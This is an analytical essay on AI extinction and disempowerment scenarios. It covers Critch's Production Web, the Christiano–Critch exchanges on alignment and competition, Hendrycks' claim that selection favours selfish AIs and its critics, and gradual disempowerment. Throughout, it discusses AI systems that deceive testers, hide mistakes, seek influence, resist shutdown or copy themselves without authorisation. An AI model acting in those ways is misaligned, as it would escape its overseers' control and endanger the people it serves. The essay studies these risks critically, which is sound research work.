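Critch offers two ways of explaining the extinction in the Production Web. On the agent-focused account, many agents destroyed humanity together and none of them was the main cause. On the agent-agnostic account, competitive pressure to produce led to processes that took control from people and then wiped them out. He compares the two accounts to chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. Both can be true. The first suggests giving all the agents a strong preference against marginalising people, and the second suggests reducing the pressure.

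But accounts that agree about what happened can still disagree about what would have happened otherwise. If humanity would have been saved had every AI system strongly preferred to keep people in charge, then the outcome did depend on what the agents were like, though not on which of them moved first. So "agent-agnostic" can only mean that other agents with similar preferences, in the same positions, would have produced the same result.

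Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, gave a similar explanation in a comment as tkgilbert. He wrote that the term "agent-agnostic process" applies when people's roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the important decisions better than the particular firms do. He said one should ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. He thought the most likely route to disaster was a form of market failure that might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies.

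These questions are easier to investigate than "competitive pressure", but they also show how little the label specifies. In his comments on the post, Critch mentions antitrust law as a reason company boards can't agree to slow down together. A government could address both men's concerns by permitting safety agreements while acting against AI monopolies. Still, too much competition and too little are different causes, and a RAAP could involve either.

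Critch declines to call these processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it's worth. For readers who want to call them agents, he suggests an informal definition: an agent counts as a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) if its boundary cuts across those of several other agents and it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. The definition leaves open which processes are agents. A traffic jam carries on when one driver turns off the road, but few people would call it an agent, so his reluctance seems sensible. He also puts quotation marks around "care" when he writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. This answers the objection that he treats competition as a villain, but he still needs to explain what the pressure consists of.

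### Is competition a control loop?

Critch does say what drives agent-agnostic processes. If one is robust, he writes, that is probably because "there's a control loop of some kind that keeps it functioning". In his Production Web story, the loop is competitive pressure, which keeps the world "on track" towards faster and more powerful production and eliminates slower producers, such as humans. Someone who had identified this loop could predict that machines will replace people without knowing the order in which the replacements will happen.

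Robustness and agent-agnosticism are close to persistence and plasticity, the two properties by which Nagel recognised goal-directed processes. These properties don't imply a control loop, because a marble in a bowl has both, and so does the lake of fish farms. It makes no difference which farmer switches off his filter first, and if a court forces one farmer to keep his on, the others still switch theirs off. The outcome is robust because every farmer gains the same $299 by polluting, and no feedback is involved.

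A control loop also needs a goal, a monitor and an effector, as in a thermostat. "Faster and more powerful production" gives a direction but no level at which the pressure would stop. The missing level may not matter, but something still has to detect that production has fallen short and respond.

Early in the story, investors could push a firm back toward automation, though Critch doesn't mention them in this role. They expect a certain return, read the accounts and can replace a chief executive. If a firm rehired its human managers and its profits fell, investors might appoint someone who would automate again. This would be a real control loop, but it works only if investors can tell what the firm is doing. Later in the story even the directors can't, and the firms need little outside money. So if this loop gets the production web started, something else must keep it going.

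Automation might instead work as a ratchet, which turns only one way because a catch stops it from slipping back. A ratchet has no goal and measures nothing. A firm that dismisses its managers loses what they knew, and would find it expensive to go back to employing people. Firms might automate for many reasons, such as a strike, a tax break or a fashion among executives. If few ever went back, the economy would become more and more automated even if competition had little to do with it.

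Critch wondered whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust", and one commenter preferred it, arguing that robust things are hard to change while resilient things recover from changes. A ratchet is robust in this sense but not resilient, because if somebody lifts the catch and turns the wheel back, the wheel stays there until something pushes it forward again.

The two explanations predict different responses to a ten-year government ban on automated management. If investors are running a control loop, firms would look for ways around the ban and automate again as soon as it ended. If automation is a ratchet, firms would rebuild their lost skills during the ban and automate again only when new reasons arose. Stopping the control loop would require changing what investors want or what they can do to a firm that doesn't deliver it, whereas keeping some managers in practice might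 be enough to counter the ratchet, since firms could then easily return to human management.

Critch's wording also suggests selection as a mechanism, since firms that don't automate "fall behind" and the pressure "eliminates" slow producers. Selection has a feedback loop but no monitor. Whether it can transform an economy depends on how much faster the automated firms grow and how often firms switch back, and Critch gives no figures for either.

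### Four stories by one author

The versions of the Production Web are supposed to show that the outcome doesn't depend on the details, but Critch chose which details to change. The story about engineers is the story about managers with some words replaced, and he marks the deletions and additions so that readers can compare them. In both, firms that don't automate begin to fall behind, which creates a strong pressure on all of them to automate. This claim is the one that needs testing, and Critch doesn't vary it.

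Critch could have varied other things in his stories. Some firms might have had patents or loyal customers and no need to hurry. Buyers might have paid more for goods from companies with human managers, or a few large countries might have kept their strict rules and refused to trade with the rest. A later review of the post objected similarly that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. The reviewer pointed out that big companies can be inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. He expected that more work on the stories could answer most of these objections, and said he had made everyone he mentored on AI alignment study the post.

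Critch also writes that if readers find the stories fairly easy to imagine, this is probably because they find the background market forces fairly realistic. That is probably true of many readers, but how easily they imagine the stories isn't strong evidence about markets, since people can easily imagine things that won't happen.

The stories are still useful as a rough version of what Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call an isolated causal mechanism. They show that *if* competition rewards automation at every step, it doesn't much matter where automation starts. To show that this is true of actual economies, one would need real cases, such as several industries that began to automate in different ways and reached the same outcome, while comparable industries with weaker competition didn't.

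### Who wants the production?

In the comments under the post, Critch argued at length about the mechanism, mainly with Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman, who also work on AI risk. Kosoy first wrote that the failures looked like ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants don't pursue their owners' goals. Critch asked whether she inferred this from a particular decision or just from the bad ending. The question was reasonable, because in the lake example every filter does what its owner wants and the ending is still bad.

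Christiano thought the story strongly suggested misalignment. Critch had written that the firms' "true objectives" are opaque networks of parameters, which their makers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the software boom. Christiano took this as a direct statement that the firms are misaligned, and Critch accepted the word, though he would have preferred "imperfectly aligned".

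Critch says that each company could "loosely be described" as maximising production. Christiano asked, as Elster might have, why any company would do that if its AI systems serve its shareholders, and how firms come to pursue production if none of their systems has that goal. Competition may force everybody to produce and invest as much as possible, but that doesn't determine what people do with the proceeds.

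He saw two ways something in the web might come to value production for its own sake. Someone who wanted production only for the profits might hand it over to a system that valued it for its own sake, which would be a failure of single-system alignment. Or the firms together might form a new agent with that aim. But Critch hadn't described such an agent, and had chosen not to treat the processes as agents.

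Another commenter doubted that companies even now try to benefit their shareholders rather than raise the share price. Critch also thinks the trouble may already have started, since many people feel used by their employers in ways that have nothing to do with their own values. Christiano replied that this shows the economy serving some people better than others, which is a common and important complaint but different from the claim that firms fail their own shareholders.

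Critch's main reply was that alignment comes in degrees, and that it is dangerous to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. This is a fair warning about small errors that build up, but the errors in the calculation build up only because nobody corrects them. If a company's directors review its AI system every month and correct it, the multiplication starts again from 1 each time. So it matters a great deal whether the directors keep doing this.

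### Boards that stop checking

Critch imagines a company run by an automated chief executive that is well, but not perfectly, aligned with its board. At first the two meet regularly, and the board corrects the system's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to hold fewer of them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but none manages to arrange it.

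Critch calls this a bargaining failure, and says the post would have been clearer if it had used that term more often. This is the two lenders' dilemma again, with boards in place of lenders and check-ins in place of human checkers. It is a better mechanism than the control loop because it is clear who decides and why, but it is a different one, with no feedback loop, and it depends on the payoffs. Critch says that the check-ins make a company "sluggish and uncompetitive", but he doesn't say whether this harm outweighs the benefit of better decisions.

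Christiano replied that the automated chief executive in this story is a standard example of a misaligned system. It keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board wants. If it does good things only when someone can check, and understands that its other actions will lead to the directors' deaths, then it has the fault that alignment researchers are trying to prevent. He had also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. The machines in the story still get electricity and new factories, so he asked why aligned machines wouldn't put the same effort into supplying food and oxygen when people were running out.

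Critch answered that by then the machines would have gradually become less aligned. Companies can bargain successfully over simple objectives, such as producing more, but not over complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Each board lets its own system become slightly less aligned and wishes the others wouldn't.

Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, the system needs only minor corrections, as Critch thinks, and the problem is that companies won't spare even two days. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano is right to call the system badly misaligned.

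Either way, better alignment means the board gives up less by cancelling meetings to move faster, because a system that understands what its directors want and acts on it needs few of them. A chief executive could serve its shareholders perfectly and still pollute everybody's water, just as a farmer's filter obeys him by staying off. Critch's argument is therefore stronger if the harm falls mainly on people outside the company, but in his story the shareholders die too.

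### What a small handicap costs

Critch's argument about boards rests on a claim about selection. He thinks that entities that use their resources only to acquire more tend to win against entities that want something else, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano agreed that the first kind tend to win, but thought they would do so "very, very slowly".

He gave an example. If people save 99% of their income on average and he saves 95%, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold his share of it will have fallen by about half. The answer depends on an assumption that he doesn't state. The simplest one is that everybody earns the same return and that wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate. Christiano's wealth then grows 95/99, or about 96%, as fast as the economy, and the part of his original share that he keeps is

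*10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 0.69*

So he would lose about 31% of his share, not half. He would lose half if he saved only about 91.5%. The correction strengthens the argument, since the handicap reduces his share by even less than claimed. He would also be about 6,900 times richer than when he started, provided that nobody took his property, the condition Bostrom attached to the same point.

However, the assumption of equal returns matters more than the arithmetic. A company with frequent check-ins may invest less and also earn a lower return on what it invests. The same formula covers this if we replace 95/99 with the ratio of the two growth rates. Someone whose wealth grows 90% as fast as the economy keeps 40% of his share while the economy grows 10,000-fold. At 75% he keeps 10%, and at 50% he keeps 1%.

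If caring about people lowers saving by a few percentage points, selection won't remove those who care before they can do something about it. If it halves their growth, selection will nearly remove them from the economy. Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. He thought the advantage of ignoring human values would be larger early on, while many powerful AI systems are emerging at once, but he didn't estimate its size. Researchers could get at least a rough estimate by comparing similar companies that review their AI systems' decisions more and less often.

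On the assumption above, Christiano's loss of share depends only on how much the economy grows in total, not on how fast. A 10,000-fold expansion is about 13 doublings, which would take more than 300 years at 3% a year but only about 13 years if the economy doubled annually. The loss is the same in both cases, but faster growth gives people less time to notice and respond.

Christiano also pointed to an older argument by Shulman about two civilisations that compete to colonise space. One wants only to expand, while the other wants to fill the universe with happy people. Shulman argued that the second could expand almost as fast as the first and turn to happiness only after reaching the last accessible galaxies. Carrying the instructions for this might slow its spacecraft by a trillionth. The economist Robin Hanson agreed but noted that this strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control.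 It also helps that a spacecraft can put off spending on happiness. Living people have to eat every day, and the spending they can't put off is the 5% that Christiano doesn't save.

Other things move wealth much faster than differences in saving do. Christiano noted that taxes typically transfer far more from people who save a lot to people who save little. Investors might move to countries with low taxes, but he expected that to work even more slowly, and he thought wars usually destroy or seize property at a greater rate still. He thought that if competition does ruin humanity, the likelier causes are a space race without secure property rights or a war between blocs that save at different rates. Diplomats could work on either problem, and their work would depend little on whether managers or engineers had lost their jobs first.

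### Subculture A′ and the widget makers

When asked what advantage he had in mind, Critch described two cultures, A and B, which both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture, A′, comes to care more about efficient business than about those values. The change is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. A′ makes A more productive, perhaps through fully automated companies, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders can't suppress A′, so B lets a similar subculture grow. In this version, the danger comes from the aims of the members of A′, which the AI systems carry out. A′ isn't quite a villain, since its members may eventually lose control through carelessness, but this explanation appeals more to agents' intentions than the one in the post does.

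Christiano asked why A′ would do better than people who care about human flourishing and also invest their money to gain influence. Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to copy A′ or invest in it, so processes like A′ would multiply, and they could cooperate because they share a simple aim. Christiano then asked why copying A′ would be the easiest way in the first place. He agreed that A′ would have an advantage once everybody was copying it, but that can't explain how it got ahead.

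Critch's best candidate for an initial advantage came from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, who had suggested that groups with unified values may outcompete groups with mixed values because they coordinate better. Critch argues that in the Production Web, the parts of each culture in charge of production cooperate so well with each other that they overwhelm the cultures they came from.

Christiano tested this on an example in which the United States and China both make widgets. Critch seems to claim that the two widget industries cooperate to make more widgets, and that they cooperate better than the two countries do on anything else. Christiano asked how they would do this and why selection would favour it. They might share what they know about making widgets, but an American firm that gave its knowledge to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold it.

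Suppose an insight saves $10 million a year for any firm that uses it. If an American firm gives it to a Chinese firm, each gains $10 million. If the American firm licenses it for $6 million instead, it gains $16 million and the Chinese firm gains $4 million. Both arrangements produce the same number of widgets, but licensing leaves the American firm with more money to grow. Selection therefore favours firms that charge for their knowledge, which are also the firms that serve American shareholders best. Firms might do better still by sharing only with those that share in return, but an owner who cares about people can adopt that policy as easily as one who doesn't.

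Christiano had similarly argued that monopolies in the web wouldn't sell to each other at cost. Critch replied that they might agree to lower prices if both gained. He is right, since when two monopolies supply each other, each one's mark-up reduces the other's sales, so both can profit from a deal. But they would make the deal because both want money, not because both value production, and companies with human shareholders make such deals too.

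Critch could also appeal to the speed and creativity with which automated companies negotiate. This is a reason to expect automation, but not to expect that automated companies will stop serving people, since, as Christiano had said earlier, a company with aligned AI systems would also be fully automated. Critch needs a reason why systems that don't serve people would bargain *better* than systems that do. He suggests that selection for speed and simplicity favours the less aligned parts of each company. Perhaps negotiators with one simple aim reach agreement more often than negotiators with a long list of human concerns. Researchers could test this with AI systems in a laboratory, but Critch cites no such test. He ended this part of the exchange by saying he would try to turn the main confusions into a new post.

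### Would aligned systems stop the process?

Kosoy granted that several AI systems, each serving a different user, might reach a result worse for all the users. But she thought that if each system were aligned with its user, the users could ask their systems to design better ones that cooperate. The systems would even have a reason to become cooperative if they saw a small chance that others would do the same.

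The two lenders show why a small chance could be enough. Each earns 2 if both dismiss their checkers and 3 if both keep them. Suppose one lender's AI system adopts the rule "keep the checkers if, and only if, the other lender's system has this rule too". If the other system lacks the rule, the first dismisses its checkers and earns 2, as before. If the other system has the rule, it earns 3. So if the other system has the rule with probability *p*, adopting it gains *p* on average, which is worthwhile however small *p* is. But each system has to be able to verify the other's rule. If inspecting the other system costs 0.1, *p* has to be greater than 0.1, and if systems can fake the rule, adopting it may not be worthwhile at all.

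Shulman put more trust in governments. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total that he put at over $130 trillion. AI and computing are even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including them, and a handful of governments could then force a slowdown. He compared their motive to the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other, and considered it much stronger than the motive to slow climate change. He concluded that aligning individual AI systems reasonably well would remove most of the danger.

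The number of parties matters a great deal, as the fish farm example shows. Each unfiltered farm does $1,000 of damage a month, spread equally among the farms on the lake, and a filter costs $300 a month. With a thousand farms, a farmer who switches off his filter bears $1 of the damage. With three farms he would bear $333, so he would keep the filter on even without a pact. With four he would bear $250 and switch it off, but four farmers can probably reach an agreement. Shulman allowed that the situation could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

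Another commenter offered a version of the war story meant to get around Shulman's argument. In it, the AI systems try to serve their countries but are bad at military bargaining. They commit to instant retaliation and persuade their leaders, in good faith, that this is the safest policy. Shulman thought it implausible that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that were so bad at foreseeing the result. The commenter replied that leaders might see the systems do well in other fields and assume they were good at this one too, especially if a rival was in a hurry. That seems possible, but it relies on leaders misjudging the systems' abilities as well as on competition.

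Shulman wrote that competition is the main reason companies would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, came to a similar view. He thought that failures of coordination and failures of alignment both make the story much more plausible, and that it would no longer be very plausible if people largely fixed either one. If he is right, competition is one of two causes the story depends on, and the process isn't agnostic about what kind of AI system carries it out.

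Critch agreed with Shah about this but disagreed with Shulman about the odds. He saw a 10% or greater chance that, within the century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. Both figures were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because AI researchers had become more willing to discuss such outcomes and governments had begun to press for regulation. Shulman replied that the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

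## Natural selection among AI systems as the proposed mechanism

Paul Christiano proposed his own mechanism in 2019, two years before he pressed Critch to say what drives his processes. The second part of Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* is about patterns that seek influence, meaning anything that tends to keep and extend its own power, such as an organism, a corrupt bureaucrat or a company obsessed with growth. He worried that developers would unintentionally produce AI systems like this.

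Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly scoring what a large network of adjustable numbers does and adjusting the numbers to raise the score, rather than by writing its behaviour by hand. Christiano describes this as a search through possible policies, or ways of choosing what to do. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world well, some of them may seek influence. Such a policy would deliberately score well, because developers change or discard systems that score badly, which would leave it without influence. Its score wouldn't distinguish it from a policy that simply aims to do the job.

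Training is a case of reinforcement, but it reinforces scoring well, which on Christiano's account both influence-seeking and well-meaning policies can do. So training fails to remove influence-seeking but doesn't favour it over good intentions.

Influence-seeking might be common because, as Christiano points out, many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. If 90 of 100 equally high-scoring policies sought influence, picking one at random would go wrong nine times in ten. But training gradually modifies policies that already work, rather than picking one at random, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it knows enough for influence-seeking to be useful. Christiano gives both considerations and says he doesn't know how often training would go wrong.

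After release, influence-seeking systems would at first make themselves useful and look harmless, and selection would occur as people gave the successful ones more to do. Christiano compares attempts to suppress these systems to an immune system, and argues that suppression would work only as long as the suppressors understood more than the systems did.

### From three conditions to selfish machines

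In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied natural selection to AI development as a whole in the paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals have to differ (variation), later ones have to resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants have to spread faster than others (differential fitness). The conditions don't mention genes, so Hendrycks can apply them to web browsers. As more websites stopped working in Internet Explorer, its users moved to Chrome, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

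He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. They will differ because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They will resemble their predecessors because developers adapt existing systems, or at least reuse their designs and training data. People will copy some systems more than others. He is surely right, but products such as breakfast cereals also meet these conditions, so we can infer little from this about what sort of AI system will spread.

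Hendrycks's second claim is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then readier to mate, and the killers leave more cubs. Similarly, an AI system with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the instruction "don't break the law", so it may do better for its owner. A system will also tend to last longer if it is hard to switch off. Hendrycks argues that the usual reasons for animals to help each other won't protect people, since AI systems aren't our relatives and the most capable ones would gain little from exchanging help with us.

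Each of these examples depends on facts about the market. The lawbreaking system does better only if the money from its crimes exceeds the cost of fines and lost customers. A company may also refuse to buy a system it can't switch off.

The definition of selfishness is also too broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even without intent. By this definition, a spreadsheet that puts someone out of work can be selfish too. If "selfish" means only this, widely used AI systems may well be selfish, but it doesn't follow that they will deceive their owners or resist shutdown.

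Hendrycks also argues that competition has already been eroding safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas nobody can read off what a modern network has learned. But developers adopted these networks because they worked better, and the opacity was a by-product, like the sound a heart makes. Competition didn't protect transparency when the opaque method was much better, but this is weak evidence that competition favours selfish traits.

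### Copies, models, products and firms

To check any of this, we have to know what is competing. Suppose a supplier runs a million identical copies of one model. If one copy did something to avoid being switched off, that would affect selection only if the copy differed from the rest, perhaps in its stored notes or instructions, and later copies inherited the difference.

Models differ, but there are few generations of them. Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. This might be true of programs that copy and alter themselves, but a developer that releases three models a year would release 240 in 80 years. With so few generations, a model's price or launch date could easily matter more to its survival than its character.

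Customers usually choose a product, which combines a model with instructions, software and a price. A model that hides its mistakes could spread because it came with the best accounting program. In that case its dishonesty would not have helped it spread, and might disappear when the supplier changed models.

Selection could also act on firms. Among lenders, it could favour those that use AI instead of human staff, which would fit the title of Hendrycks's paper, "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". But this could happen even if every AI system were honest and obedient, so evidence that firms are replacing people with AI doesn't support the claim that AI systems are becoming selfish.

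### Inheritance when engineers rewrite each version

A trait can spread among customers and then vanish because engineers remove it from the next release. The equation that Hendrycks cites, by the population geneticist George Price, allows for this:

*Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄*

Here *z* is how much of a trait a system has, *w* is the system's growth factor, and a bar marks an average. The first term, the covariance of growth and the trait, represents selection and is positive if systems with more of the trait grow faster. The second term, an average weighted by growth, covers changes in the trait between a system and its successor.

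Suppose two AI systems each have half the market. One hides 10% of its mistakes and the other hides 30%, so the average is 20%. Customers prefer the second system because it seems to make fewer mistakes, and its use grows by half while use of the first stays the same. The average, weighted by use, rises to 22%. If the developers then retrain both systems and lower each rate by five percentage points, the average falls to 17%, even though selection favored hiding mistakes.

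Retraining can also increase hiding. Hendrycks points out that people reward an AI system for saying what they believe is true, which may teach it to tell them what they want to hear. If retraining had raised hiding by five points instead, the average would have reached 27%, and most of the increase would have come from reinforcement.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They note that AI developers borrow heavily from each other, which tangles the lines of descent, and sometimes replace a whole design at once. They think both make the process less like natural selection. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research finds the same flexibility alarming. It expects evolvable AI systems to inherit traits that their predecessors acquired, and to improve by design without waiting for useful mutations, so they could change very fast.

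These views are compatible. Design speeds up change and gives it a direction, so it matters a great deal whose aims the design serves.

### Dogs as well as wolves

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Lewontin's conditions leave out who does the selecting. Dog breeders often picked meek, obedient animals, and killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. The dogs varied, their traits were heritable, and some left more offspring than others, so natural selection in Lewontin's sense took place, and it made them less aggressive. Hendrycks uses this broad sense when he shows that selection will act on AI systems, but his conclusion that they will become selfish relies on what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses. He discusses the distinction in an appendix, but sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich grant that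 selection happens either way, but argue that its result depends greatly on whether it is blind.

The most important criticism of the argument seems to be that AI systems are domesticated. Biologists commonly call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people have decided which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. Domestication doesn't make them safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might want its AI systems to be lethal.

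Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, dislikes applying any biological metaphor to engineered systems, because engineers are responsible for what they make in a way that no one is responsible for evolution. This objection would also apply to talk of domestication. But it concerns responsibility, and a company can be fully responsible for a product that spreads because competition rewards it.

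A clever AI system might work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would pretend only if it was already selfish, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. But selection never explains where a variant comes from. If training produced a deceptive system by accident, as Christiano fears, selection would keep it if it could pass the tests. Boudry and Friederich accept that such a catastrophe is possible, but they would call it Darwinian only if the deception built up over many generations, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

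### Breeders who answer to a market

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They still thought the comparison with domestic animals was too comforting. In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argued that developers will select AI systems for cognitive capacity, and that people control animals only because animals have less of it.

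Boudry replies that programmers have been improving chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess computer can only play chess. Someone choosing an AI system to run a company needs one that understands people and can act in the world, and those abilities could also help it get around its owners.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare failures. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses. A developer who tests it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then use it a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. The example shows how breeding can go wrong, but not that the failures would help the system spread.

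Müller and colleagues also pointed out that many different parties select AI systems. A company may prefer docile systems, while platforms prefer ones that keep people clicking. Boudry compares these platforms to tobacco companies, which made cigarettes as addictive as they could. He says the harm came from human aims such as profit, not from blind evolution.

That is a good answer to someone who thinks that AI systems will develop selfish drives, but anyone who gives it accepts much of what an agentless story requires. Tobacco companies chose which cigarettes to make, and smokers chose which company to buy from. If a company had made its cigarettes less addictive, it might have lost customers to the others, and addictive cigarettes would have spread whatever its directors wanted. Each step has an intentional explanation, but the spread of addictive cigarettes could also have a functional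 one, with selection among firms as the feedback loop.

Boudry and Friederich consider competition between firms and point to the history of aviation in response. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and led to expensive legal settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

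In aviation, though, crashes are public and harm the customers themselves. A customer who can't detect an AI system's mistakes may prefer a system that hides them, and a developer who insists on honesty then loses sales. If the harm falls on other people, as with the fish farms on the lake, even a customer who knows about it may not mind. Public reports of AI failures would help with hidden mistakes, and legal liability would help with harm to others. Both would make the market for AI more like the market for flights. Without them, a developer's good intentions might make little difference to which systems spread.

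### If AI systems went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case, where AI systems copy themselves without supervision, differ from one another and compete for computing power. Such systems could well become selfish, and would be dangerous. They compare this to a domestic animal that "goes feral" when it escapes and breeds without human control.

Natural selection among programs already happens on a small scale in Tierra, a simulated world inside a computer where short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. According to Boudry, experiments of this sort have produced parasites and deception that nobody designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents write modified versions of themselves, is a case of breeding rather than natural selection because, as Boudry points out, people chose the programming tests that largely decide which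 agents get to produce successors.

Blind selection would also make feral AI systems hard to remove. Suppose that a million copies are loose on the internet, and that 100 of them are a variant that hides better. A clean-up program deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the variant. The survivors then multiply at equal rates until the next clean-up. Each clean-up makes the variant 50 times as common relative to the ordinary copies, so it makes up about 20% of the population after two clean-ups and about 93% after three. This example includes every part of the mechanism, and the result is the opposite of what the people running the clean-up want.

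Boudry accepts that such systems would be hard to eliminate and thinks some will probably get loose one day. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He relies on obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones, so his optimism depends on domestication continuing to work on other systems.

How close AI systems are to evolving by natural selection is disputed. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in the host computers to copy themselves without authorisation. The researchers acknowledge that this copying isn't yet a result of evolution. Natural selection would also require the copies to differ in ways that their own copies inherit and that affect how long they last.

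### An evolutionary pressure without a population

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that AGI will act on human societies as "an evolutionary pressure", but the mechanism they describe isn't selection. Societies have always had conflicting aims, such as economic growth and a healthy environment, but slow decisions and weak links between institutions have kept these conflicts from doing too much damage at once. They argue that AGI would speed up decisions and tie institutions together, turning conflicts that used to smoulder for decades into crises.

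Sornette and colleagues don't specify a selection loop, in which societies that cope better with AGI grow or serve as models for the rest. They do say that harsh customs, such as abandoning the old in times of scarcity, once helped groups to survive. That is closer to a selection claim, but it concerns the past. And if AGI brought the whole world to a single crisis, there would be only one case, so no selection among societies could take place.

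Sornette and colleagues do offer an ordinary causal mechanism. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another within milliseconds, and the market became highly unstable. Fast, closely connected systems can fail like this without any variants or inheritance. The remedy they recommend, mandatory delays before decisions with large or irreversible effects, also follows from the argument about speed, so they could drop the word "evolutionary" without weakening their case.

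### What nobody in the dispute has measured

Neither Hendrycks nor Boudry and Friederich measured which traits of AI models survive users' choices, retraining or retirement. Müller and colleagues state that their reply to Boudry is not based on any data. They appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delay when the damage could be irreversible. The principle may be a good reason to ban self-copying AI systems, but it isn't evidence that selection is making AI systems more dangerous.

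Boudry comes closest to citing evidence. He says that developers respond to deceptive behaviour by training it out of later versions, and he cites a post by Will Rinehart, who says that newer models do better on alignment tests. But scores could rise because developers retrain their models, because customers abandon the bad ones, or because the models get better at taking tests. Only the second would be selection by users, and the third would not show that the models are better aligned.

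In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) say that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeding and an open ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want regulators to assess the whole system around a model, including whether that system meets the conditions for evolution.

To study which traits survive, researchers would have to record the traits of many models at release, then track how many people use each model, which ones developers build on, and when each is withdrawn. They would also have to compare models of similar price and ability, since a flattering model might last because it was cheap. Models that anyone can download would be easiest to study, because researchers can see which ones people copy and modify. If flattering models lasted longer than comparable models that didn't flatter, and their successors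 flattered too, that would be evidence of selection for flattery. Researchers would need a separate test of whether models that resist being switched off last longer, and owners may notice that trait much sooner.

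## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that no longer need people

Hendrycks expects competition to make AI systems selfish. According to an argument from January 2025, companies, governments and cultures could stop serving people even if AI systems stay obedient, because these institutions have served people largely out of need for them, and AI could end that need. Kulveit (2025) presented the argument in a forum post, *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *Position*.

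Companies have needed workers, governments taxpayers and soldiers, and culture artists and audiences. A company loses its workers if it treats them badly enough, and a government harms itself if it ruins its taxpayers. If AI systems could do people's jobs better or more cheaply, a company could run without staff and a government could live on taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect managers and officials to come under pressure to replace people, and those who resist to lose out to those who don't. The economy could then keep growing while people got less and less from it. Because people need substantial resources to live well, they might even die out. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, and aligning each system individually wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

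*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that surviving people are permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. It rates influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), so people could be numerous and rich and still score close to 0. Much of the dispute is about who has the influence, which a single score for everyone can't show.

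### Participation and growth

The argument contains two functional explanations. The first is that institutions have served people because doing so secured people's participation. The second is that institutions that can do without people will come to serve their own growth instead.

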